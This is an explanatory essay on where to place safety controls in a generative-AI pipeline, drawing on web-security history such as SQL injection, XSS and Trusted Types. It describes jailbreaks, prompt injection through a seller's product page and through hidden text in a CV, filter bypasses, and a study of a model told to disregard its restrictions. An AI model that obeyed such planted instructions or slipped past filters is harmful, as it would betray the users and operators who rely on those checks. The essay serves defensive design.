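# Where safety controls belong in the pipeline of a generative system

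## At which points can a generative system be checked, and what is a graceful failure?

A generative system is software that produces text, images or code in answer to a request. It uses a model, today usually a large language model, which builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary software collects the request, fetches documents, and displays the answer or acts on it. The pipeline is the whole sequence, from the incoming text to whatever displays or acts on the result. Operators add safety controls to the pipeline to stop or change material that could do harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, reports a growing recognition that safety is a property of the system at least as much as of the model. Where to place a control is therefore a separate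 design question, because its position determines what information it has and how much the system has already done by the time the control runs.

### One request, from arrival to log

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that her new kettle leaks, asks whether she can return it, and wants the assistant to cancel a second kettle she ordered by mistake.

When her message arrives, the system has its text, her account, any earlier conversation, and the system prompt, which is the shop's standing instructions to the model. An input filter, which checks a prompt or document before the model processes it, can pass the message, alter it or reject it. Nothing has happened yet, so the shop loses almost nothing if the filter rejects the message. But the model hasn't written an answer either, so the filter has to work from the question alone.

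An input check does not always finish before the model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for a kit for building AI agents, describes two ways to run one. In blocking mode, the model waits for the check's result. In parallel mode, the default, the check and the model start together to save time, so the model may use a tool before the check finishes. The system could then reject a request that it has already carried out.

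Next the assistant fetches the returns policy, the customer's order record and the product page, and adds them to the text that the model will process. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, which lays out the order of checks in the company's NeMo Guardrails library, puts a separate check here, after the one on the user's message. The earlier check could not cover these documents because the assistant had not yet fetched them. In addition, a marketplace seller from outside the shop wrote the product page, and the model now has access to private data from the order record.

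While the model generates, a control can use the partial answer, the probability of each possible next token, and the numerical states inside the model, which exist only at this stage. A generation constraint limits the model or its sampling during this stage, for example through trained refusal or a restricted set of next tokens. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, that checks on internal states typically require access to the model's internals. A shop that rents its model over the internet probably lacks that access. By this stage the shop is already paying for computation, and if it streams the answer, the customer has already read the start of it.

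The cancellation doesn't fit this sequence, because an assistant with tools works in a loop. As NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it, software acts on the model's output and returns the result to the model as further input. The order is therefore cancelled before the model has written its final reply. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four places for a check: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that cancels orders, in which the run pauses until someone approves the cancellation.

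An output filter can check the answer once it is complete. A filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it is called an exchange classifier. By this point the system has used all the time and computation needed to generate the answer, and it may have run tools, but the user hasn't seen or used any of the answer unless it was streamed.

The point of use is where output takes effect, such as a browser, a database, an email program or a tool call. Until this point, it is not clear which program will receive the text and what that program treats as a command. A string that does nothing in a text message may run as code in a web page. Output sanitisation depends on knowing the destination, because it changes output so that the receiving program cannot treat it as a command. NIST warns about output that fills part of a web page or forms a command that runs without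 human supervision. For custom tools, OpenAI advises builders to put the check right beside the tool that causes the side effect.

The logs are the last point at which the system can be checked. They can hold the message, the documents, every verdict, the answer and the actions, and an investigator can later compare them with the customer's complaint. Logs offer more information than any other point, but they come too late to prevent the harm in question and help only with later requests.

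### Three threats, and who suffers

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get an answer that the operator wants the system to withhold. NIST classifies the attacker in this case as the system's main user, who works through ordinary queries. Suppose someone discovers that the shop's assistant runs on a general-purpose model and asks it for help with a weapon. If the attempt succeeds, the user is satisfied and files no complaint, while the people who may be harmed are outside the conversation. The user can also harm the shop and its other customers, since the possible goals NIST lists include extracting the system prompt, exposing private information and manipulating tools.

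A prompt injection often comes from someone who never talks to the assistant. For example, a dishonest seller can add a passage to a product page that is meant for the model, not for shoppers. The seller only needs to be able to change something that the system will later fetch. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The attack may leak an honest customer's personal details or give her advice that serves the seller, under the shop's name. An input filter that reads only the customer's message won't detect the attack, because her message is harmless.

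Sometimes there is no attacker. François and colleagues mention medical speech-to-text tools that put made-up treatments into the records of patients, who may never have used the software themselves. In the shop, the assistant might invent a longer return period, causing a customer to miss the real deadline. Or a filter for violent content might block her when she writes that her kettle exploded. She will usually cooperate with any remedy, whether by rephrasing, complaining, or asking for a human.

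François and colleagues observe that a user's intent is hard to discern and may change over time. A control designed for jailbreakers therefore also affects users who mean no harm.

### Scores, thresholds and bypasses

Many filters for harmful content are classifiers. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains a classifier as a machine-learning model that people train, on many examples, to sort content into categories. Typically it produces a score *s* for each item, and the operator chooses a threshold *t*. The filter flags the item if *s* ≥ *t*. The exploding kettle is a false positive, a harmless item that the filter flags. A harmful item that it passes is a false negative. The two error rates are

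- false positive rate = harmless items with *s* ≥ *t*, divided by all harmless items
- false negative rate = harmful items with *s* < *t*, divided by all harmful items

As the threshold rises, the false positive rate can only fall or stay the same, while the false negative rate can only rise or stay the same. To lower both, the operator needs a better classifier or better input for it. Microsoft offers the threshold as a severity setting, so a control can, for example, flag all content of medium severity or higher, or only the most severe content.

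A filter's error rates can mislead when harmful requests are rare. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the shop receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and that its filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. The filter flags 90 of the harmful messages and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which is 999, so about 92% of the messages it flags are harmless.

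It also matters whether a published figure describes the filter or the whole system. Wang and colleagues measure the filter with a "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that it accepts as safe. Their "attack success rate" measures the whole system by counting attacks that end in a harmful answer, so the filter must allow the exchange and the model must produce the harmful content. If a prompt gets past the input filter but the model refuses it, only the pass rate rises.

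A bypass happens when harmful material gets past a control that should have stopped it. The check may return a false negative, it may be down, or the material may travel by a route that has no check. In OpenAI's kit, for example, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so a builder who relies on those two leaves the traffic in between unexamined.

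### Fail open, fail closed

Every operator has to decide what happens when a control stops working. A control that fails open lets traffic through, while one that fails closed stops it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a design flaw and traces it to the wish to "fail functional", to keep the service running and support costs low. If a customer service assistant fails closed, a crashed filter takes it offline, whereas most customers would never notice the crash if it failed open. OpenAI's guardrails library carries on by default if a check cannot run, but builders can choose a stricter mode that raises an error.

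The classic argument for the strict choice comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles for multi-user systems, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the system denies access by default and identifies the conditions that justify an exception. They argue that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person soon complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to admit someone it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the default with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

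By this standard, a filter for harmful content starts from a weak position because it passes everything it finds no reason to refuse, which is the exclusion design that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. For free text there may be no practical alternative, since no shop can list every acceptable sentence. For tools, the shop can list the few actions that its assistant may take and refuse all others. Failing closed helps only when the operator's software can detect that the check has broken. A working filter that gives a harmful message a low score will pass it whether the system is set to fail open or closed.

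Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the facts may have changed. For example, a shop that approves a seller's page once and never looks again will miss any later edits. Configuration can also leave gaps. Microsoft warns that an agent's settings completely replace those of the underlying model. In its example, an agent has a violence check on user input and final output but none on tool traffic, so nothing scans the tool calls or responses for violence.

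Failing closed can also create a security problem. Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing authorised people from using a system as a security violation, alongside theft and tampering. An attacker who can crash an assistant's filter can shut down customer service if the assistant fails closed, or bypass the filter if it fails open. MITRE gives a hardware example of failing open, in which some network switches broadcast traffic to everyone, including the eavesdropper, when an attack overfills an internal table. Which outcome is worse depends on what the control protects. OpenAI recommends failing closed for sensitive cybersecurity actions if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable. A shop's assistant could reasonably fail open when answering product questions and still fail closed for refunds.

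### Six tests of graceful failure

Saltzer and Schroeder explained that no designer can promise a control will prevent *all* unauthorised use, because proving it would mean showing that the designer had anticipated every threat. So it makes sense to ask in advance what happens when a control fails. A profile of the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by The Dish (2008), said that the most critical thing about a security measure is "not how well it works but how well it fails". Caudill (2021), a security practitioner, adds that good systems fail gracefully under attack as well as during common faults. Attackers differ from accidental faults because they can look for the weakest spot and return to it.

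A failure is graceful if it does limited harm, someone notices it, it can be repaired quickly, and other controls keep working. Two further tests are how much the control burdens honest users every day and how much it helps people who are trying to defeat it.

1. How much harm passes when the control is beaten? One bad answer is different from a technique that works on every question, and NIST uses the word "universal" for attacks that succeed across a range of queries. The damage also depends on what the assistant can do. If it can cancel one customer's order, a successful attack costs one order; if it can edit the whole database, the same attack costs far more. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the powers its job requires, limits the damage in this way.

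2. Does anyone notice? A blocked customer complains and a successful jailbreaker doesn't, so complaints alone give a badly skewed picture. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet: a thief can get in, but only by leaving damage that the next user will find. They add that software rarely offers this comfort, since a clever intruder can undo the traces.

3. How fast can the operator repair it? The shop can change a rule or a threshold in its own software. If the weakness lies in the model's training, the shop must wait for the company that trains the model.

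4. Do other controls still stand? Defence in depth means using several controls so that one failure does not decide the outcome. It works only to the extent that they fail separately. Two filters built on the same classifier may miss the same message. MITRE's advice against failing open is similar in spirit: divide a system so that a fault in one part doesn't bring down the rest.

5. What does it cost honest users? Over-blocking, another name for false positives, is the obvious cost. Delay is another, which Wang and colleagues measure as the difference in average response time with and without the filter. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that protection must be easy to use, or people would apply it wrongly.

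6. What does an attacker learn from a refusal? A jailbreaking user sees each refusal and can try again. A message that names the offending category, or a refusal that always arrives before the model could have answered, narrows down which control fired. The seller who planted text in a product page usually gets no such reply, unless he opens a customer account and tests it himself. Secrecy is a poor foundation here, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design holds that a mechanism should not rely on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Still, a control can be public in design and sparing in what it reveals about each attempt.

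The last two tests conflict. An explanation that helps the woman with the exploded kettle rephrase her complaint also helps a jailbreaker rephrase his request, and the shop has to write one message for both.

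## Where did web developers stop injection attacks?

Online shops had to handle text from hostile strangers long before they had AI assistants. A customer types a surname, a search term or a review, and the shop's software passes it to a database or puts it on a web page. An injection attack succeeds when the database or browser carries out part of that text as an instruction. Web developers have tried to prevent this at nearly every point between the incoming request and the program that uses the text, and many of those attempts are old enough to evaluate.

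### A surname that breaks a query

Most business databases accept commands in the language SQL. Suppose an employee of the shop looks up a customer's balance by surname. The shop's program takes a half-written command, adds the surname between two apostrophes, and sends the result to the database as one piece of text. For a customer named Smith, the database receives

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'
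```

and returns the balance. For a customer named O'Brien, it receives

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Brien'
```

SQL uses apostrophes to mark where data begins and ends. The database therefore reads the surname O'Brien as O and tries to interpret Brien as the next part of the command. That isn't valid SQL, so the database reports an error.

The apostrophe in Ms O'Brien's name accidentally causes an error because a customer's text can end the data early and continue as part of the command. In SQL injection, an attacker deliberately uses this flaw to add commands that the database can carry out. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, traces the flaw to programs that build queries by joining strings with text from users.

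If the shop rejects every surname that contains an apostrophe, Ms O'Brien can't open an account, but if it accepts them, the query is still open to attack. An apostrophe is harmless unless it ends up in a badly built query, and a check on arrival has no information about how another part of the program will use it.

A parameterised query removes the fault. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

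```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database works out the whole structure of the command from this, including the missing value. The program then supplies O'Brien separately as that value. The database is no longer looking for the end of the data, so it treats the apostrophe as part of the name. If an attacker supplies SQL commands instead of a surname, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match.

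No part of this process detects attacks, so it has no score or threshold and doesn't produce the false positives that a classifier does. The change that stops the attacker also lets Ms O'Brien, whose name contains an apostrophe, see her balance.

OWASP ranks four main defences in this order:

1. Parameterised queries. OWASP wants teachers to present these to developers as the way to write database queries.
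2. Stored procedures, which keep the SQL in the database itself so that the application only has to call it and supply values. They are as effective as parameterised queries, provided nobody builds SQL by joining strings inside the procedure.
3. Allow-list validation, for parts of a query that cannot be parameters, such as the name of a table or the direction of a sort. The program translates the user's choice into one of a few values that the developer wrote. If a customer asks for the cheapest kettles first, the program itself inserts the SQL word for ascending order.
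4. Escaping all text from users, which OWASP marks "strongly discouraged".

Escaping means marking each special character so that the database treats it as data. In many databases, doubling an apostrophe does this, so O'Brien becomes O''Brien. The method can work, but the program still sends commands and data as one piece of text, so it is safe only if the escaping routine and the database always treat the same characters as special. OWASP calls escaping frail and says it cannot guarantee that the method will prevent every SQL injection.

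OWASP recommends checking input as a second defence, even where the program uses parameters. But it warns that valid data, such as the surname O'Brien, may still be unsafe to join into a query. It also recommends least privilege. A login page needs to read usernames and passwords but not change them, so it should use a database account that can only read. Stored procedures, another defence against injection, can undermine least privilege. Some companies that adopted them on Microsoft's database server had only three standard roles to choose from, and only the owner role could run the procedures. Their web applications ended up with full control of the database, so a successful intruder gained it too.

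### PHP's magic quotes

The designers of PHP, a programming language for websites, tried to spare developers this work by escaping text as soon as it arrived. The feature, called magic quotes, began in PHP 2 as a convenience for people who wanted to pass form data straight to one database. It put a backslash before each single quotation mark. PHP 3 extended it to double quotation marks, backslashes and null characters in everything visitors sent through web addresses, forms and cookies. Magic quotes were on by default in PHP 3 and 4. By then the feature also had a security purpose, which the PHP manual later described as stopping beginners' code from being dangerous.

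With magic quotes on, the name O'Brien reached the shop's program as O\\'Brien. If a beginner then inserted it into a query, and the database accepted a backslash as an escape character, the query worked, and in that one case the feature did what its designers wanted.

Much of what visitors type never goes into a database, though. If a program showed the surname on a confirmation page, the customer would see a stray backslash. Even widely used software had this bug. Other text reached the database by a route that magic quotes did not cover. Suppose the shop stores Ms O'Brien's surname safely. The database treats the backslash as an escape mark and stores the plain name, including the apostrophe. A month later, another part of the program fetches the surname from the database and joins it into a new query. PHP adds no backslash because the surname didn't come from a visitor's request, so the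 original fault returns.

The feature also protected only text inside quotation marks, which left numbers and column names exposed. The SQL standard escapes an apostrophe with a second apostrophe, so adding a backslash gave no protection in databases that followed the standard strictly. PHP's escaping function could also fail with some multibyte character encodings. Because the feature worked automatically, developers might not know it was on, or might assume it protected them from unrelated attacks. A program that worked on one server could misbehave on another with a different setting.

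PHP's documentation eventually recommended turning magic quotes off while they were still on by default. In November 2005 the core developers decided to drop them from PHP 6. That version stalled, so the developers deprecated magic quotes in PHP 5.3 and removed them in PHP 5.4.

A better escaping function would have solved the problem with character encodings, but not those with the confirmation page or the stored surname, because when a request arrives, PHP cannot determine where each value will be used.

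### Cross-site scripting, and why the destination matters

Browsers have the same weakness as databases. A web page arrives as one stream of text containing words to display, instructions for laying them out, and programs to run. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker inserts text into a page, and other people's browsers run that text as a program. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the name comes from early attacks that stole data across sites, and that it now covers the injection of almost any content. The attacker's program runs as part of the shop's page, so it may be able to impersonate the customer, watch what she does or steal her data.

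The standard remedy for text that should appear exactly as someone typed it is output encoding. The shop's software replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. The difficulty is that a browser applies different rules in different parts of a page. Suppose a marketplace seller trades as O'Brien & Sons. Correct encodings of the name include

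```
in the text of the page:      O&#x27;Brien &amp; Sons
as a value in a web address:  O%27Brien%20%26%20Sons
in a string in JavaScript:    O\x27Brien \x26 Sons
```

The encoded versions of the seller's name are not interchangeable. An ampersand in a web address separates one value from the next, and the version for page text still contains ampersands, so using it in an address would split the name. In other places, the wrong encoding makes an attack possible.

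Contexts can also sit inside one another. A value in a link needs encoding first for the web address, then for the HTML attribute that holds the address. (HTML is the language that describes a page's structure.) If an attribute contains JavaScript, the browser decodes the HTML encoding before running the script, so HTML encoding alone gives no protection. OWASP tells developers not to put outside text in some places at all, such as the bare body of a script, because encoding cannot make it safe there.

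OWASP uses this to explain why a filter on incoming requests is a poor defence against XSS. Some developers write one piece of software that intercepts every request and validates or encodes its contents. When the seller registers his business name, that software has no information about whether the name will later appear in a heading, a link or a script. It would need this information for every value in every request, and OWASP thinks that supplying it would make the design so complex that developers would almost inevitably introduce another flaw, possibly a worse one. Such filters also tend to check form fields and web addresses but overlook cookies and other parts of the request that may end up on a page.

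OWASP acknowledges that an input filter can work in a very specific application, such as one where users send and the site displays only letters and digits, but such a site could not accept a business name like O'Brien & Sons.

Its general rule is to encode text as close as possible to where the program adds it to the page. The code that inserts the seller's name at that point also determines that the name goes into a link. Modern web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, do much of this encoding automatically, and OWASP reports that applications built with them have fewer XSS bugs. Developers can still switch the protection off. React, a popular framework, discourages this by naming the feature *dangerouslySetInnerHTML*.

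Sometimes a developer can avoid encoding altogether. A script can pass the seller's name to the browser through *textContent*, a property that sets the text of an ordinary page element. The browser displays the name without parsing it as HTML, much as a database handles the value in a parameterised query without parsing it as SQL. The developer should *not* encode the name first, because customers would then see the codes.

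Encoding doesn't work when the shop wants sellers to write product descriptions with headings and bold type, because the browser would display their formatting instructions as text. The shop needs an HTML sanitiser, a program that removes dangerous elements and keeps the rest. Sanitising is harder than encoding because it depends on correctly predicting how a browser will interpret what is left in. OWASP warns that people regularly discover bypasses and that browsers change, so operators have to keep the sanitiser up to date.

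It also warns that changing text after sanitising it can easily undo the protection. If another part of the program shortens the sanitised description to fit a search page, or passes it to a library that rewrites it, the browser receives HTML that the sanitiser never checked. Sanitising should therefore come after every other change to the text.

### How the add-on filters fared

All of these repairs require changing the application. A company with hundreds of old programs would much rather put a filter around them, and web developers tried this in several places.

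A web application firewall inspects traffic from the internet and blocks requests that contain known attack strings before they reach the application. OWASP calls these firewalls unreliable because people regularly find new ways around them, and does not recommend them for preventing XSS. They leave the underlying flaw in place, and they miss attacks that happen entirely inside the browser, because those may not produce a suspicious request to inspect. This assessment is the judgement of experienced practitioners, and OWASP gives no measured bypass rate. A firewall could still reduce the risk while a developer repairs a known flaw, since the operator can add a rule without changing the application.

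A firewall is also another program that an attacker can target. The *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes a SQL injection flaw in Fortinet's web application firewall, FortiWeb. The flaw could let an attacker run database commands without logging in.

Google tried putting a filter, the XSS Auditor, in its Chrome browser. It looked for script that appeared in both the request and the returned page. Such a match may mean that an attacker hid script in a link and a careless site copied it into the page. The Auditor therefore had more information than a firewall that sees only requests, and it ran right beside the point where the script would run.

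The Auditor failed anyway, and on 15 July 2019 Sepez (2019) proposed in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that Chrome drop it. His list of reasons began, "Bypasses abound." The Auditor also stopped some legitimate sites from working. Eric Lawrence of Microsoft explained in the discussion that a page may innocently contain script that was also in the request. The Auditor could not tell whether the site's developer had intended that script to be there.

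Lawrence also described how an attacker could deliberately trigger a false positive and learn from the Auditor's reaction whether a page on another site contained certain text. The Auditor itself created this leak, and Sepez reported that fixing all such leaks had proved difficult. He added that after a detection there was "nothing good to do". Blocking the page harmed innocent sites and gave attackers the signal they wanted. Another Chrome developer, Mike West, approved the removal the next day, citing those leaks and regretting that the team had not been able to make the Auditor work. Chrome removed it later that year.

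Content Security Policy has lasted longer. A site sends the browser a list of the content and scripts it permits, and the browser blocks the rest. If an attacker injects a script, the browser may still not run it. Because the site's owner writes the list, the browser doesn't have to infer what the owner intended, as the Auditor had to.

OWASP strongly supports Content Security Policy as an additional layer of defence but advises against making it the main one, because developers easily make mistakes in the policy. It is especially critical of companies that impose one policy on all their sites. Customers' browsers may not support every rule, and old applications may break, after which the security team grants exceptions that leave gaps. The policy works best when developers write it for a specific application.

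Old programming habits also weaken it. Many sites use *eval*, a JavaScript function that runs text as a program. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021), a report on Google's own work, cites research on a group of web applications in which 70% used *eval* in their own code and 78% used it through third-party code. Such sites usually have to permit *eval* in their policy, which leaves a way in for attackers.

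### Google's safe interfaces

Kotowicz considers Content Security Policy relatively effective when a server inserts hostile text into a page. It is less suited to DOM XSS, in which a page's own script passes text to a browser function that interprets it as code. (The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's working copy of the page.) The site's owner generally wants that script to run, and a policy that allows the script also allows the flaw. DOM XSS consistently made up more than half of the XSS flaws that outside researchers reported to Google's reward programme.

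Depending on the browser, there are around 60 functions through which text can turn into code in this way. A large site may call them from thousands of places, and a reviewer would have to trace the text at each one back to its source. Google stopped its developers from using these functions directly. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Bangert, 2021) describes a set of safe replacements that validate or encode text as required. A checking program rejects any code that calls the original functions, before that code can become part of a product. Google extended the system to tens of thousands of engineers, and Bangert reports that XSS flaws in its code became less frequent over a two-year deployment.

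Checks on source code can miss things, such as scripts that a page loads in an unusual way, so Trusted Types moves enforcement into the browser. Once a site switches it on, the browser's risky functions no longer accept ordinary text, only a special kind of value. A script can obtain this value by passing text through a policy, a short piece of code that the developer writes to make the text safe. If a programmer forgets this step, the mistake breaks a feature instead of creating a security flaw, and testers or customers are likely to notice. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because text cannot run as code unless a policy allows it.

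Reviewers benefit as well. They can concentrate on the policies, sometimes a single function, instead of searching the whole application.

By July 2021, according to Kotowicz, more than 130 Google services, including Google Photos and Google Contacts, enforced Trusted Types. They made up over 80% of the most sensitive services built on the company's main web framework. Google had seen no DOM XSS in the applications that enforced Trusted Types.

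That zero is limited evidence for Trusted Types. The report appeared only about two years after a web-standards group adopted them, and it doesn't compare the services with similar ones that hadn't made the change. The services had also benefited from Google's earlier work on safe libraries and strict content policies, so the result isn't due to Trusted Types alone. Some old code also remained exempt. Google had received no reports of flaws in that code, but Kotowicz acknowledges that XSS was still possible there and describes the exemptions as a known risk that Google tracked separately.

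A second, more cautious estimate comes from confirmed DOM XSS flaws that Google's automatic code analysis had missed. Google concluded that Trusted Types could have prevented at least 61% of them. The rest came from bugs in HTML sanitisers, the design of the old AngularJS framework, and exemptions of the kind just described. A policy can force all text through a sanitiser, but the browser accepts whatever the sanitiser returns, so a faulty sanitiser can still let an attack through.

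Adopting Trusted Types took work, though perhaps less than one might expect. An automatic search of Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, found 108 incompatible places in nearly a million lines of code. Developers could fix three quarters of them trivially, without writing a policy, and the editor has enforced Trusted Types since January 2021. At Google, most of the fixes were in shared libraries, which made later migrations easier. Google also ran the browser in a mode that reports violations without blocking them, so developers found most of the breakage before customers did. Facebook had a harder time, as early tests on its main application found a long tail of violations. In 2021 Kotowicz still described migration as largely manual.

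OWASP now lists Trusted Types among the few controls that eliminate entire classes of DOM XSS, where most others only reduce the damage.

### Is SQL injection rare now?

Parameterised queries have been available for many years and take little effort to write, and there is some evidence that SQL injection has become uncommon. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications, moves injection from third to fifth in its ranking. The category covers 38 types of weakness, including cross-site scripting (XSS), which OWASP describes as frequent but low in impact, and SQL injection, which it describes as infrequent but high in impact.

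The latest edition of the other well-known ranking, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), seems to contradict this. It ranks XSS first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. SQL injection was sixth in the 2019 edition, which Security Magazine covered in *MITRE, CISA, DHS Announce 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019).

These rankings count different things. OWASP measures the share of tested applications that have a given weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as an application with one. MITRE starts from published reports of individual flaws, and its list draws on 39,080 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). A weakness can affect a small share of applications and still generate many reports. If only one application in a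 thousand had a SQL injection flaw, a set as large as OWASP's would contain 2,800 such applications. OWASP notes that injection has more published flaws than any other category in its list and is among the categories testers examine most, which probably raises the number they find.

SQL injection could have risen from third to second on MITRE's list without becoming more common, because the previous second-place entry, a type of memory error, dropped to fifth that year.

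A third way to measure the problem is to count the flaws that attackers have used. MITRE's list gives the number of flaws of each type that appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It counts 4 for SQL injection, 7 for XSS and 20 for OS command injection, the highest of any weakness. In OS command injection, hostile text reaches the computer's operating system instead of its database. By this measure, injection in general is a large part of the problem, though SQL injection contributes little to it.

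The few cases can be severe. In August 2026, SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported a SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a program for analysing company data, that let attackers without an account become administrators and take sensitive data. Lee (2026) reported in *Weekly Security Brief* that CISA added another to its list in October, in a network-management product from Arista.

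Fairly few applications have SQL injection flaws, but the flaws are still common among published vulnerabilities and dangerous where they occur. Parameterising a query protects only that query, and a single query built by joining user input into a string elsewhere in the same program can expose the database.

*CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) summarises CISA's August 2026 review, which lists injection among a small group of avoidable errors that account for a disproportionate share of real attacks. In the agency's catalogue, 41.5% of entries belong to types of weakness that have been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes their persistence more to software companies' culture and slow adoption of secure design than to the difficulty of the problem.

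### What the repairs required

The fixes that lasted changed how text reaches the program that interprets it. Parameterised queries do this for databases, and *textContent* and Trusted Types do it for browsers. These fixes had to be applied close to where the text is used, because only there is it clear which rules apply. Location alone was not enough, since the XSS Auditor also worked close to that point but relied on guesses about which scripts were legitimate. Filters are still useful as extra layers. Input validation can catch an odd value before it reaches a query that someone forgot to parameterise, and a content policy may stop a script that gets past the encoding.

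Operators have a real reason to favor filters. A company that buys a program with a SQL injection flaw usually cannot rewrite it, but it can install a firewall the same day. The structural repair has to come from the maker. In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, written for CISA, Lord, Cable and Zabierek therefore urge manufacturers to eliminate whole classes of defect such as XSS and SQL injection.

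Even a perfect structural repair only controls whether text can act as a command. If a seller submits a false product description, a parameterised query will still store it and correct encoding will display it as written. OWASP points out that an attacker can also often replace one legitimate value with another, such as a different customer's account number, without injecting anything. A parameterised query doesn't check whether the user may see that account, so the application has to check separately. Failures of such checks rank first in OWASP's 2025 list.

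The repairs also relied on the ability of databases and browsers to keep data separate from commands, which other programs may lack. SQL has a strict grammar, so a database can set the structure of a command before it receives any data, and a browser can display a string without interpreting it as code. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection.

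## Can the web's repair be built into a language model?

The warning comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, a technical director at the centre, published in December 2025. He had noticed that colleagues with long experience of web flaws assumed prompt injection was the same sort of problem, and he argues against that assumption.

1. A database treats commands and data differently.
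2. The repairs that worked, such as the parameterised query, enforce this difference.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It takes all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and predicts the next token.

A model therefore has no exact counterpart to the parameterised query, and David C thinks there is "a good chance" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

The third premise needs some help. A processor also does nothing but carry out the next instruction, yet engineers have added memory tags that stop it from running data as code. Perhaps someone could add a similar boundary to a model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why this is hard. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the standard design, the word "cancel" gets the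 same embedding whether the shop wrote it or a dishonest seller did. Later layers then combine information from all the tokens. At the point where the model settles on its next step, its internal state includes a sum of the form

*state = Σ (weight × information from trusted tokens) + Σ (weight × information from untrusted tokens)*

The assistant can use the seller's product page to answer a question about the kettle only if the second sum is sometimes nonzero, and whenever it is nonzero, the page can influence the model's decisions. Databases don't have this problem because they can search for a surname without working out what it means.

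Pant and colleagues conclude from this, and from the fact that training covers only finitely many wordings, that no defence inside the shared computation can guarantee safety against every rewording of an attack. They call perfect prevention "impossible", which is a little stronger than what they prove. A model might behave correctly on all the untested wordings, although the operator couldn't know that from the tests.

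### A CV with hidden text

David C suggests also thinking of the model as something that people can get to act for them in a system they can't access themselves. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

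Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he doesn't think any repair will remove the confusion. He advises developers to make attacks less likely and limit the damage they can do, chiefly by restricting the model's tools and privileges. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

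That advice doesn't fit the CV example well, though, because the model needs no tools. It only produces a score, which is what the candidate wants to change. The recruiter could have a person read the CVs as well, but that would take up much of the time the system was meant to save. So it still matters how far developers can make the model itself less confusable.

### Marking which text is data

The simplest method is to put outside text between tags and tell the model that everything between them is data. David C says that even this can make injection harder. But tags are also text, so a seller can type imitation tags into his product page.

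Developers can prevent exact forgeries. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) labels each block with a random code that changes with every request, so the seller can't know it in advance. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) puts untrusted data in a separate message type and relies on the software that assembles the prompt to keep text from breaking out of it. Both marks are reliable, but the model may still ignore them. Shkolnikov acknowledges that his labels amount to an instruction and carry no formal guarantee.

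Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether models use such marks. They trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, then added a sentence telling the model to disregard its restrictions. The model should ignore this sentence if it comes from a user, but has much better reason to comply if it comes from the operator. Before the training, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the operator's instructions. After the training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training had made the model less sensitive to who wrote the sentence, and the model had probably learned to recognise a suspicious sentence instead.

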